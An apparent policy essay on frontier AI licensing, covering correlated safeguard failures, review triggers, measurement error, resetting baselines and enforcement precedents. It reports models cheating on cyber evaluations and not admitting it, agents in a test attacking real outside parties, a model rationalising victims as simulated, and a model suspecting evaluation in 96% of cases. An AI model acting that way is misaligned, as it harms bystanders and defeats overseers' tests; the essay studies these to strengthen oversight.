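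Safeguards are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely. AI safeguards often aren't independent, because a developer may build several from the same model, and a request worded to get past one may get past the others. The table shows how much this matters.

| Safeguards | Failure rate of each | Rate at which all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, as filed | 10% | 0.1% |
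| Independent, all weakened | 20% | 0.8% |
| Two always fail together, the third is independent | 10% | 1% |
| All three always fail together | 10% | 10% |

The third row describes an omission that a regulator could easily overlook. If a developer runs both filters on the same model to save money, each filter may still fail only 10% of the time, so every number in the filing remains true, but the combined failure rate could rise tenfold. A filing should therefore state which safeguards share a model, training data or software, and the developer should report any new dependence between them even if their individual test results haven't changed.

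Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a combined failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.8%, the chance is about 55%. This assumes that the attempts are independent too, which probably understates the risk, since a persistent attacker learns from each failure.

These numbers are illustrations, since there is still no accepted estimate of catastrophic risk to add or multiply. But block rates and the overlap between two filters' failures are measurable. A regulator should ask developers to test safeguards together as well as separately. A joint test measures the combined failure rate directly, without assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

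### The case against aggregation

Hindsight is a serious problem because an investigator who reads thousands of log entries after a disaster can pick out eight that seem to lead to it and call them a pattern, even if nobody could reasonably have noticed it beforehand. Regular checks are the best protection. If a developer has to look for recurring causes every month, as EU financial firms do, it will have a dated record of what it knew and how it judged the facts. Officials should then assess each month's judgement on the information available at the time. A developer that made a reasonable check and found nothing has a good defence.

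Companies also need to know when they have reached the threshold, and they can't tell from a rule against omissions that are "material in the aggregate." The SEC abandoned its proposal partly for this reason. The EU's rule is more definite because it sets a period of six months and a minimum of two incidents.

The drawback of definite numbers, however, is that a company can stay just below them. In 1999, SEC staff thought investors would regard it as significant if managers misstated earnings up to an amount just short of a threshold. Under an AI rule, a threshold should likewise mark the point at which a developer must file, without making omissions below it automatically acceptable.

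The objection with the most history is that aggregation will make companies file everything to protect themselves. When the FDA published new draft guidance on device changes in 2011, manufacturers claimed it would increase 510(k) submissions exponentially. Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing the draft through legislation in 2012, according to the law firm Sidley (2017), so nobody found out whether the manufacturers were right. The FDA's 2017 guidance includes the comparison with the last cleared device, which shows that a rule on cumulative changes can at least survive in an industry that strongly opposes extra filings.

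Securities regulators today also worry about excessive disclosure. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) asked the public how the SEC could avoid requiring companies to disclose immaterial information. According to BigLaw Reporter's *SEC seeks feedback on proposed changes to company disclosure requirements*, he has also cited Justice Thurgood Marshall's warning, in a 1976 Supreme Court case, against burying shareholders in an avalanche of such information.

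The danger is smaller for AI licensing. Thousands of listed companies publish filings for investors who have to compare them, whereas an AI regulator might supervise a dozen developers. Aggregation also only requires a developer to track small events internally and file one combined notice if the total becomes material, rather than file each one.

Many companies told the SEC they couldn't afford internal tracking. AI developers are in a better position, because a licence would already require them to log every change, and their software could compare the current system with the baseline every night. Skilled people would still need time to decide whether 30 small differences matter together. A small developer might reasonably do that review every three months.

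Judging omissions together can also be unfair to careful companies. A developer that logs every minor incident gives the regulator plenty to add up, while one that logs nothing appears to have a clean record. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by counting missing logs as an omission. It should never count a change as evidence of dishonesty if the developer reported it on time.

### What AI laws contain now

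California, New York and Illinois have no express rule for judging small omissions or incidents together. Their definition of catastrophic risk weighs against doing so, since it requires the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident. A transparency report is due after a substantial modification, and a developer could decide in its framework either to measure modifications cumulatively or to compare each version with the one before.

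The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to judging small omissions together. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain that the act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and doesn't require providers to report mere incidents. A provider therefore has no general duty to report a series of minor failures, however often they recur. The act does group some breaches of EU law as a "widespread infringement". One form covers acts with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, that one operator commits at the same time in at least three member states. This combines breaches across countries rather than over time, and it doesn't turn several minor omissions into a serious one.

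The six-monthly Model Report in the EU's Code of Practice also covers accumulated changes to the most capable models. But the code doesn't specify when several small changes together require an earlier report, and a developer that assesses each change separately may not notice that one is due.

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the government could add such a rule when it writes the criteria for substantial modifications. The rule would only need to require developers to compare each version with the one in their last full report.

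### Matching the method to the omission

Until legislators act, a regulator can set licence conditions that let it judge small omissions together. No single method of doing this works for everything a frontier developer might leave out.

| What happened | Suitable method | What resets the count |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty small changes to filters and standing instructions, all recorded or reported | Distance from the approved baseline | The regulator accepts a new baseline |
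| Five harmless failures of the same file-access restriction in a month | Same safeguard or apparent cause within six months | Each incident drops out after six months, unless it belongs to a continuing attack |
| Several wrong test results in one filing | Adding the errors, without netting one danger against another | The developer corrects the filing, but the errors stay on its record |
| Unrelated facts missing from several teams' reports | Evidence about competence | The developer shows that its reporting process works |
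| Small errors that staff knew about and left uncorrected | Evidence about honesty | No automatic reset |

A yearly reset would be a mistake for any of these, since a frontier developer can make hundreds of changes in a year and could plan them around the date. A clause for a licence might read:

> Omissions, changes or incidents are material if they are material together, even if none is material alone. To judge the effect of changes, the licensee must compare the present system with the approved baseline, not with an earlier version of its own, and only the Office can accept a new baseline. Two or more incidents within six months count as one if the same safeguard failed or they have the same apparent cause. Incidents in one continuing attack count as one whatever the period. The licensee must not split a change to keep its parts below a threshold, or offset a weakness in one safeguard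 against an improvement in another without the Office's consent. The licensee must check for material combinations every month and keep a dated record of the result. When it finds one, it must send the Office a single combined notice within the time limit for a single material fact.

The words "without the Office's consent" in paragraph 4 allow sensible trades between safeguards. A developer may have good reason to loosen a filter that annoys programmers and improve its monitoring instead, but the regulator should decide whether the new combination is as safe as the old one.

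Under paragraph 5, the time limit starts when the developer has information that reasonably suggests a material combination, as it does for a single material fact. If an automated comparison produces an alert on 3 May, the developer can't wait for the end-of-month check.

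## When a frontier AI licence should be reviewed

A developer that finds small changes that are material in combination must notify the Office, but the clauses so far do not oblige the Office to act on the notice. A review trigger is an event, a measurement or a date that obliges the Office to look at the licence again and decide whether the reasons for granting it still hold. Often they will, and the licence will continue unchanged.

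Drafters can choose from seven kinds of trigger. Each has gaps, so a licence needs several.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Six months since the last review | Changes that nobody noticed or reported | Harm that occurs before the next date |
| Training compute | A planned run above a set number of operations | Large training runs, before they start | New tools, weaker filters, longer reasoning, more efficient training |
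| Measured capability | A model completes half the steps of a hacking test | Dangerous skills, whatever produced them | Skills that the test doesn't cover or the model doesn't show |
| Change in safeguards or use | A developer starts using a new model internally | New risks from a model that is itself unchanged | Changes the developer doesn't report, and changes outside the company |
| Incident | A model attacks a real computer system | Failures that no tester foresaw | Weaknesses that haven't yet led to an incident |
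| Accumulated change | A total rise of 10 points on a risk test | Many small steps in the same direction | Dangers outside the test |
| Loss of evidence | A model recognises the test behind a filed claim | Claims that have lost their support | Claims that never had any evidence |

### Dates and computing power

A set review date prompts a review even if everyone at the company and the regulator has missed a problem. Choosing the interval is difficult. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). At that pace, a company would release about 15 models between six-monthly reviews.

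One way to set the interval between reviews is to measure how fast a dangerous capability grows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded the faster trend. A regulator that chose yearly reviews on the November figure would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold between reviews (2^(12/8)), but on the February figure it would grow 5.9-fold. To keep task length from doubling more than once between reviews, the regulator would have needed a review every 4.7 months, and possibly more often. The Office should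 therefore be able to shorten the interval without new legislation.

A trigger based on computing power can work earlier than a test, because developers know roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argued that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but that governments often learn of them only after training or even deployment. Belfield suggested that developers first give notice of planned frontier runs, and that regulators could later require a risk assessment before each run and perhaps approve some runs in advance.

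A compute trigger works only while more computing power remains the main source of more capable models. Belfield acknowledged that big improvements in algorithms or in ways of spreading training across many sites would weaken the case for it. He also expected each leading company to carry out a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Google's four releases are consistent with that, since a company can make several products from one large run. But they show how much a developer can release without necessarily setting off a compute trigger.

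### Measured capability

AISI tests AI models' hacking skills on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run. This range has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the designers had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

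Suppose a regulator had granted a licence in April because the best models could defeat only weak networks. That was no longer true by December, but a yearly review would not have been due for another four months. A trigger tied to Zero Energy would have started a review after the first successful run.

A review that waits until a model completes the whole attack in The Last Ones comes rather late, because the model already has the dangerous skill by then. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI records how many each model completes. A regulator could start a review when a model first completes half of them.

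Success rates can also miss progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). More attackers can afford an attack that costs 60% less, so a capability trigger should include time and cost as well as success.

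The developer may also improve a model without changing its name. The Decoder reported that one version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the later version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier one had never solved, so the improvement was probably real. A licence should specify how many attempts a test requires and apply the trigger to every version in use.

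In the Zero Energy test, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A regulator can't tell from a score how much the router's misconfiguration raised it. A capability trigger should therefore start a review rather than automatically suspend the licence.

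Models also cheat in tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and found that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is and cause a false alarm, but a model that gets round network restrictions to find an answer may warrant a review anyway.

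### Changes in safeguards and use

If a developer needs approval to use a weaker filter, the regulator will examine the filter before the developer installs it. A review trigger is more useful when a change affects other parts of the licence. For instance, if a developer gives a model to a new class of customers, the old estimate of how often people will try to misuse the model may no longer be accurate.

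A safeguard can also become inadequate without changing. If a filter misses one dangerous request in a hundred, each miss becomes more serious when the filter is used with a new model that can break into a hardened network. A capability result should therefore prompt a new assessment of whether the existing safeguards are good enough.

Amodei's November proposals would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before general release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The first two are good triggers because they have clear dates and come before any customer can use the model. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and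 asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Under a licence, the Office would decide, and it could compare the report with its own tests.

### Incidents that outsiders discover

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their research systems during a routine test. AISI had set AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted on the live internet against people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*.

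The testers discovered this, not the developer, so a review that depended on the developer's own report could have come later or not at all. The Office should have to review a licence after a serious incident, whoever reports it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then repeated the test in simulations. In the real incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It often attacked again in the simulations, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. An incident at one developer is therefore a reason to look at its competitors' licences too, at least by asking them a short written question about whether their models behave the same way.

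### When a test no longer supports the claim

The evidence for a licence filing can weaken even while every statement in it remains true. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. Suppose a developer's licence filing claimed that such a model doesn't try to escape monitoring, and cited its good behaviour in tests. If the model suspects a test almost every time, that behaviour is weak evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, though it may well behave just as well in ordinary use. None of the other triggers would necessarily start a review, because the system hasn't changed and nothing has gone wrong.

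In tests, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model believes the situation is unreal. Regulators should do the same. If a model suspected it was being tested, the developer shouldn't be able to dismiss a failure on those grounds, and shouldn't rely too heavily on a pass.

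Engadget reported that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An analysis finished in December 2025 was less than a year old at the time. A developer whose licence relied on such an analysis would have had to explain why the analysis was still valid.

To make this trigger workable, the licence should list the main safety claims in the approved baseline and the test that supports each one. Each entry should give the model version, the settings and the date, and state when the result would no longer support the claim. This might happen if models start scoring above 90% on the test, if they recognise it as a test in more than half of runs, or if someone discovers a fault in it. The Office can then reopen one claim without re-examining the whole licence.

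### The FRONTIER Act's early assessments

The FRONTIER Act provides two ways to start a verifier's assessment before the next six-monthly one is due. The bill doesn't license developers themselves, so an early assessment leads to a report and doesn't by itself put any permission in question.

Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary may demand an ad hoc assessment at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives three purposes: to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer has carried out corrective actions, and to monitor significant changes in risk, expressly including changes after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. These purposes cover most of what a regulator would want, but the section never requires an assessment and sets no deadline for one. A stronger version would require an assessment after every critical safety incident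 unless the Under Secretary explained in writing why it was unnecessary.

The verifier's seven-day duty to report, under section 5(i), applies when it determines that:

- its earlier finding of acceptable risk mitigation is no longer valid;
- the corrective actions it recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer stated in its official response to an assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading.

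The verifier can base any of these on new information, capabilities that have emerged in a model, or material changes to the model. "New information" is broad enough to include the discovery that a test has stopped working, so this is the closest the bill comes to a loss-of-evidence trigger.

Suppose a verifier found a developer's safeguards acceptable in September 2026, partly because the best models couldn't break into a hardened network. AISI published its result on 1 December. If the verifier decided on 4 December that its finding no longer held, its report would have to reach the Under Secretary and the developer by 11 December. The developer would have until 18 December to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would have another week to judge whether that was adequate. The developer would have to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary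 by 1 January. If the verifier determined that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

These deadlines are reasonably short, but they all depend on when the verifier reaches a decision, so a verifier could spend six weeks studying AISI's paper without missing one. The bill would be better if the seven days began when the verifier had information that reasonably suggested a problem, as with a developer's duty to update. The developer's transparency reports are also missing from the list, so an outdated report matters only if it undermines the verifier's own finding.

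Another provision could discourage verifiers from reporting that a test has stopped working. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence on finding that technology has made its methods obsolete, and such a report could support that finding. The bill also requires each verifier to plan how it will keep its methods up to date, and the Under Secretary could treat promptly replacing a test as part of that plan. It would be safer to revoke the licence only if the verifier kept using a method after it should have known that the method had failed.

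### A wait before a stronger model builds the next

Amodei's proposed legislation would also make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei thinks models can't yet do this without human involvement but may soon be able to, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

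METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version in which it waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable. It will still use models it considers safe to do security and safety research, Mynavi News reported. The company may lengthen the period later.

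The wait would apply while a model is still internal, when regulators have the least information about it, but it doesn't require anyone to test the model. If nobody has done so by day 60, the model will start work on its successor as untested as it was on day 1. A licence should therefore combine the wait with a review. The developer would notify the Office when training ends, send its test results by, for example, day 20, and receive an answer before the wait is over.

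Fourteen days may be enough to run existing tests. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed, twelve runs on Zero Energy would take 21 days in sequence but about two days in parallel. Building Zero Energy took five months, so even 90 days would have been too short, and the tests need to be ready before the model is.

The law would also have to define "much more capable", again using a fixed point of comparison. Developers should compare every new model with the last one that completed a full wait. Waits could also overlap when a company releases models quickly. If each of Google's four autumn models had required a 60-day wait, the first would still have been waiting when the fourth came out. Each model should have its own waiting period, which later releases neither shorten nor restart.

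The exemption for safety research is sensible but hard to police, because a model working to speed up monitoring software may find a technique that also speeds up training. The developer should log what the model works on during the wait.

Some critics think this approach is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". People who favour a wait or a review assume that a regulator can find conditions under which the next model is safe enough, and supporters of a ban would disagree.

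### One year of small changes

In an invented example, a developer and the Office agree on a risk test, and the approved system scores zero. The Office must review the licence if a single change adds 5 points or the total reaches 10. Over the next year the developer makes one change a month, and each adds 1.5 points. No single change is large enough to trigger a review, but the seventh brings the total to 10.5, so the Office must review the licence.

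The developer fails to file the changes in months 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Every three months, the Office runs the test on the current system and compares the result with the approved baseline. We assume for now that every measurement is exact.

| Month | Change filed? | True total | Total from filings | Office's retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | |
| 2 | No | 3.0 | 1.5 | |
| 3 | Yes | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
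| 4 | No | 6.0 | 3.0 | |
| 5 | No | 7.5 | 3.0 | |
| 6 | Yes | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 7 | Yes | **10.5** | 6.0 | |
| 8 | No | 12.0 | 6.0 | |
| 9 | Yes | 13.5 | 7.5 | **13.5** |
| 10 | No | 15.0 | 7.5 | |
| 11 | Yes | 16.5 | 9.0 | |
| 12 | Yes | 18.0 | **10.5** | 18.0 |

The single-change trigger never starts a review, because no change comes near 5 points. Lowering it to 1.5 points wouldn't help much, because the Office would then have to review every change the developer filed and still wouldn't know about the five it didn't file.

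The true total passes 10 in month 7. An Office that relied on filings would find out in month 12, when the true total was already 18. The retest catches the problem in month 9, two months late, whether or not the developer has been honest. Monthly retests would have caught it in month 7 but required three times as many tests. They are probably worth the cost if the test is automated and cheap.

The table also shows a gap between the filings and the retests, which by month 9 is 6 points, equal to the effect of the four changes then missing from the filings. The Office should ask about such a gap even when the total is below 10, because the gap may point to omissions.

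### Measurement error and false alarms

Real tests are not exact. The calculations below assume that test errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so a result is usually within about 2 points of the truth but sometimes further away.

If the developer estimates the effect of each monthly change separately and the Office adds up the twelve estimates, the errors partly cancel, but the total still has an error of 6.9 points (2 × √12). If the Office instead compares the current system directly with the baseline, it needs only two measurements, the error falls to 2.8 points (2 × √2), and the result does not depend on what the developer filed.

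The exception is when the developer tests the whole system every month and measures each change from the previous month's result. The errors in the intermediate results then cancel exactly, so the monthly differences add up to the same total as a direct comparison of the first and last results, provided that no month is missing.

The difference matters most for an honest developer. If twelve changes had no effect on risk, the sum of twelve separate estimates would still exceed 10 points about 7% of the time, while a direct comparison would do so about once in 5,000 times. Noisy tests also make the trigger for a single change unreliable. In the example, it should never go off, but each 1.5-point change has a 4% chance of measuring above 5, so the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve changes is 39%.

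Repeating a test reduces the error. The next table shows how often a direct comparison would give a result above 10 points in the invented year.

| Month | True total | One run at baseline, one now | Average of four runs at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 6 | 9.0 | 36% | 24% |
| 9 | 13.5 | 89% | 99% |
| 12 | 18.0 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The Office would have an 11% chance of missing the problem in month 9 with a single run at each point, and less than a 1% chance with four. An alarm in month 6 would technically be false, but it would do little harm because the system is close to the limit.

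An Office would do better to average results than to act only after two bad results in a row, each from a fresh comparison. Averaging reduces both false alarms and missed problems. Waiting for a second bad result also reduces false alarms, but at 13.5 points it would miss the problem about 20% of the time. Averaging need not be expensive. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 48 runs would cost about $8,000, excluding staff and equipment.

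Averaging over runs can't remove an error that affects all of them, such as a router that always gives the model an easy start. Someone should check the test for such errors before a review goes further.

The gap between filings and retests should also be interpreted cautiously. In month 9, the total from filings combines five estimates, and the retest has its own error. Their combined error is about 5.3 points, so a 6-point gap could easily be noise. A gap that size justifies asking the developer about it and checking the change log, but not accusing the developer of hiding something.

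### Gaming the triggers and resetting the count

A developer that knows the retest date can tighten its filters the week before and loosen them afterwards. The Office should choose the dates at random within each quarter and test the system as customers or staff are using it that day.

A developer could also manipulate the baseline measurement, because a high starting score makes later increases look smaller. If the developer runs the first test four times and submits only the highest result, the baseline will on average be 2 points too high. The true rise would then have to reach about 12 points before the measured rise reached 10. The Office should run the baseline test itself, or require the developer to submit every result and use the average.

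Resetting the baseline after a review can also hide accumulated change. Suppose the Office reviews the system in month 9, accepts it at 13.5 points and restarts the count from there. The changes in months 10 to 12 add only 4.5 points, so they do not trigger a review at the end of the year, although the system is now 18 points above the one the Office first approved.

The Office can prevent this by keeping two counts. The ordinary count restarts whenever the Office accepts a new baseline. The other runs from the first licence and never resets. When it reaches, say, 20 points, officials would have to carry out a full review and consider whether they would license the present system if they were seeing it for the first time.

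### How many reviews can an office handle?

Review triggers are easy to write, but they only work if someone can carry out the reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that policymakers would still have to develop most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions that a proposal by OpenAI depended on.

If a full review takes four people three weeks, an office with 15 technical staff, each working 45 weeks a year, can complete about 56 reviews a year. Reviewing a dozen licensed developers every six months would use 24 of these, leaving fewer than three extra reviews per developer. A single company that maintained Google's autumn pace would release about 30 models in a year, and full reviews of all of them would use almost all the remaining capacity.

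False alarms take up the same staff's time. If all twelve developers stayed at 7 points all year, their 48 quarterly retests would produce about seven unnecessary reviews using single runs. Averaging four runs for each measurement would cut this to about one.

The office can save more time by matching the scope of each review to its trigger. A claim that has lost its evidence may need only a new test and a short written decision. A retest result just over the limit might need a week of questions about recent changes. Full reviews should be reserved for serious incidents, large jumps in capability and the regular review date. The regulator should also publish how many reviews are overdue, because a trigger that leads to a six-month queue gives the public false reassurance. As a related safeguard, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditor report every year on whether there were enough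 licensed verifiers to meet demand.

### Thresholds that age

The best objection to fixed thresholds is that AI changes too quickly for them. AISI's specialists expected Zero Energy to last longer than it did, so a legislature is unlikely to choose a number that stays right for years. In June, Amodei worried that the first government actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology.

Compute thresholds can become too low or too high over time. Belfield expected them to rise so that they continued to cover only a few frontier systems. But better training methods can be a reason to lower them, because a developer can then reach the same dangerous capability with less computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic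 efficiency, even though these would often justify a lower threshold. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Models completed AISI's easiest and hardest ranges within eight months of each other, a third of the two years allowed between reviews.

A capability threshold stops working as a trigger once models solve the test every time, because the score can't rise any further even as the models become more dangerous. If the invented risk test had a maximum of 9 points above the baseline, the total would never have reached 10. A score near the maximum should therefore count as a loss of evidence.

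Companies still need to know where the limits are, and a regulator that could change them overnight would make planning impossible. A fair compromise is to fix each threshold for a year and let it expire unless the Office confirms or changes it. The numbers should be in a schedule to the licence, where the Office can move them in either direction after giving notice. A clause might read:

> The Office must review the licence within six months of the last review. It must also begin a review within ten working days after any of the following: (a) notice of a planned training run above the compute limit in the Schedule; (b) a test result at or above a capability limit in the Schedule; (c) a change in safeguards or use that the Schedule lists; (d) a serious incident involving the system or a similar one, whoever reports it; (e) a measured rise of 10 points above the approved baseline; or (f)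 information that reasonably suggests that the evidence for a baseline claim no longer supports it. The Office may limit a review to the claims affected, and must record its decision and reasons. Only the Office's written acceptance of a new baseline resets the count in (e). A rise of 20 points above the first approved baseline requires a full review, even if the Office has since accepted a new baseline. The licensee must not use a model above the research limit in the Schedule to improve the capabilities of another model until 60 days after it has notified the Office that training is complete. The Office may extend this period in writing, with reasons. Each limit in the Schedule expires after 12 months unless the Office confirms or replaces it, but an expired limit continues to apply until the Office has decided.

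Under the last sentence of paragraph 5, a safeguard stays in force even if a short-staffed Office misses a deadline. The wait in paragraph 4 starts when the developer gives notice, so a developer that delays the notice only delays its own research.

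## What to do when omissions are found

Some reviews will reveal that a developer left facts out of its filings. Suppose the approved baseline describes a model that only writes text. In May the developer lets the model run code, which needs the Office's approval, but files nothing. In November an inspector finds the change in the log. The Office could respond with anything from a reminder to the loss of the licence, and it should take six steps in this order:

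1. It secures the facts. The developer must preserve its logs, model versions and staff messages, and the Office takes its own copy of the log. If the tool looks dangerous, the developer must switch it off that day.
2. It requires a correction. The developer files the missing fact, explains why it was missing and looks for similar gaps.
3. It works out what it would have decided in May if it had known about the tool.
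4. It judges whether the developer made an honest mistake, was careless or hid the change.
5. It chooses a response, such as a warning, a penalty, new conditions or suspension.
6. It restores the baseline, so that the system and the filings match again.

Preserving the evidence comes first, because an engineer who tidies up a log may overwrite the record of what went wrong. Correcting the disclosure comes next, before anyone judges who is to blame, because lawyers will slow down a filing they expect officials to use against the company.

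In step 3, the Office should use only the evidence available in May, because hindsight can make omissions look more decisive than they were. Whether the model may keep the tool is a separate decision, which the Office should base on everything it knows in November. It might conclude that it would have approved the tool in May, but that later tests show the tool is too dangerous.

### How the nuclear regulator weighs intent

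The NRC has graded violations for decades. Inspectors consider whether a violation did harm or could have, whether it interfered with the NRC's oversight and whether it was wilful. Chairman Wright approved the draft described here, with edits, in *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, and the revised policy took effect on 27 February 2026 (NRC, 2026).

| Level | What the NRC puts there | Possible counterpart for a frontier developer |
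|---|---|---|
| I | Serious consequences, actual or possible | An unreported fault lets a model attack a hospital's computers |
| II | Significant consequences, actual or possible | Thieves could have copied the model weights for months, and nobody reported it |
| III | Moderate consequences; most wilful violations; omissions by company officials that probably changed a decision | An executive leaves out a bypass, and the Office approves a model it would have refused |
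| IV | Little potential for harm; omissions that affected the NRC's work but probably not its decision | A team forgets to report a tool that the Office would have approved anyway |
| Minor | Anything less serious; the company must still correct it | A report gives the wrong date for a routine test |

Whether a violation is level III or level IV depends partly on the answer to the question in step 3. A company can therefore commit a level III violation without endangering anyone, if its officials left out something that would probably have led the NRC to decide differently.

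The NRC normally doesn't cite a company for failing to report a condition the company didn't know about. If the company knew the facts but didn't realise it had to report them, the NRC normally does cite it. An AI regulator could adopt both rules, provided the licence specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's.

"Wilful" covers careless disregard as well as deliberate violations. The NRC considers how senior the person was, what they intended and whether they gained anything. Even a minor violation becomes more serious if the company knows about it and refuses to fix it. The NRC can be lenient when a junior employee broke a rule without managers' involvement and the company found the violation, promptly reported it to the NRC and took firm action.

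Most level IV violations carry no fine. For violations at level III or above, the penalty also depends on who found the problem and how well the company fixed it.

| Violation | Prompt and thorough fix | Slow or partial fix |
|---|---|---|
| Level III, not wilful, with no other serious violation in about two years | No penalty | Base penalty |
| Any other at level III or above, if the company gets credit for finding it | No penalty | Base penalty |
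| Any other at level III or above, without that credit | Base penalty | Double the base penalty |

The NRC can depart from this table, but the table gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes and a stronger reason to fix them. In the example, the inspector found the new tool, so a developer with a recent violation would pay at least the base penalty.

### When hiding a fact costs more than the fact

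WOKO, a radio station in Albany, New York, lost its licence for hiding who owned some of its shares, a fact that might never have mattered. Pickard, a vice-president of the Columbia broadcasting company, and his family owned 24% of the station's shares. He had obtained them by promising to help the station join Columbia's network and to supply engineers and a grand piano. For about twelve years the station told regulators that other people held the shares, and its general manager gave false testimony about them. The purpose was to hide the holding from Pickard's colleagues at Columbia.

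The FCC refused to renew the station's licence, although it had not found that the hidden shareholding was material or had affected any of its decisions, and the station's service appeared acceptable. In *Federal Communications Commission v. WOKO, Inc* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal because "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." The Court reasoned that even a pointless lie can reveal a willingness to deceive the regulator. It upheld the refusal even though the holders of just over half the station's shares may have known nothing of the concealment, and the FCC had treated other stations more mildly.

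The FCC's doctrine of "lack of candor" covers concealment and evasion as well as outright lies, if the company intended to deceive. An AI developer could want to hide a fact for a reason like Pickard's, such as keeping a new model secret from a competitor. It should instead disclose the fact to the regulator in confidence, because it did not help WOKO that the motive for the concealment was harmless towards the regulator.

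The doctrine gives officials a lot of power because it can make a trivial fact grounds for closing a business. The Court called WOKO a hard case and accepted that the FCC might have been justified in renewing the licence. Since a missing paragraph alone is weak evidence of concealment, an AI regulator should also require evidence of intent, such as a message telling staff to delete the paragraph.

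### Why the counting rule decides the penalty

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Eleven violations could therefore cost up to $31 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). The $31 million maximum would be about 0.2% of that quarter's revenue, or roughly four hours' worth.

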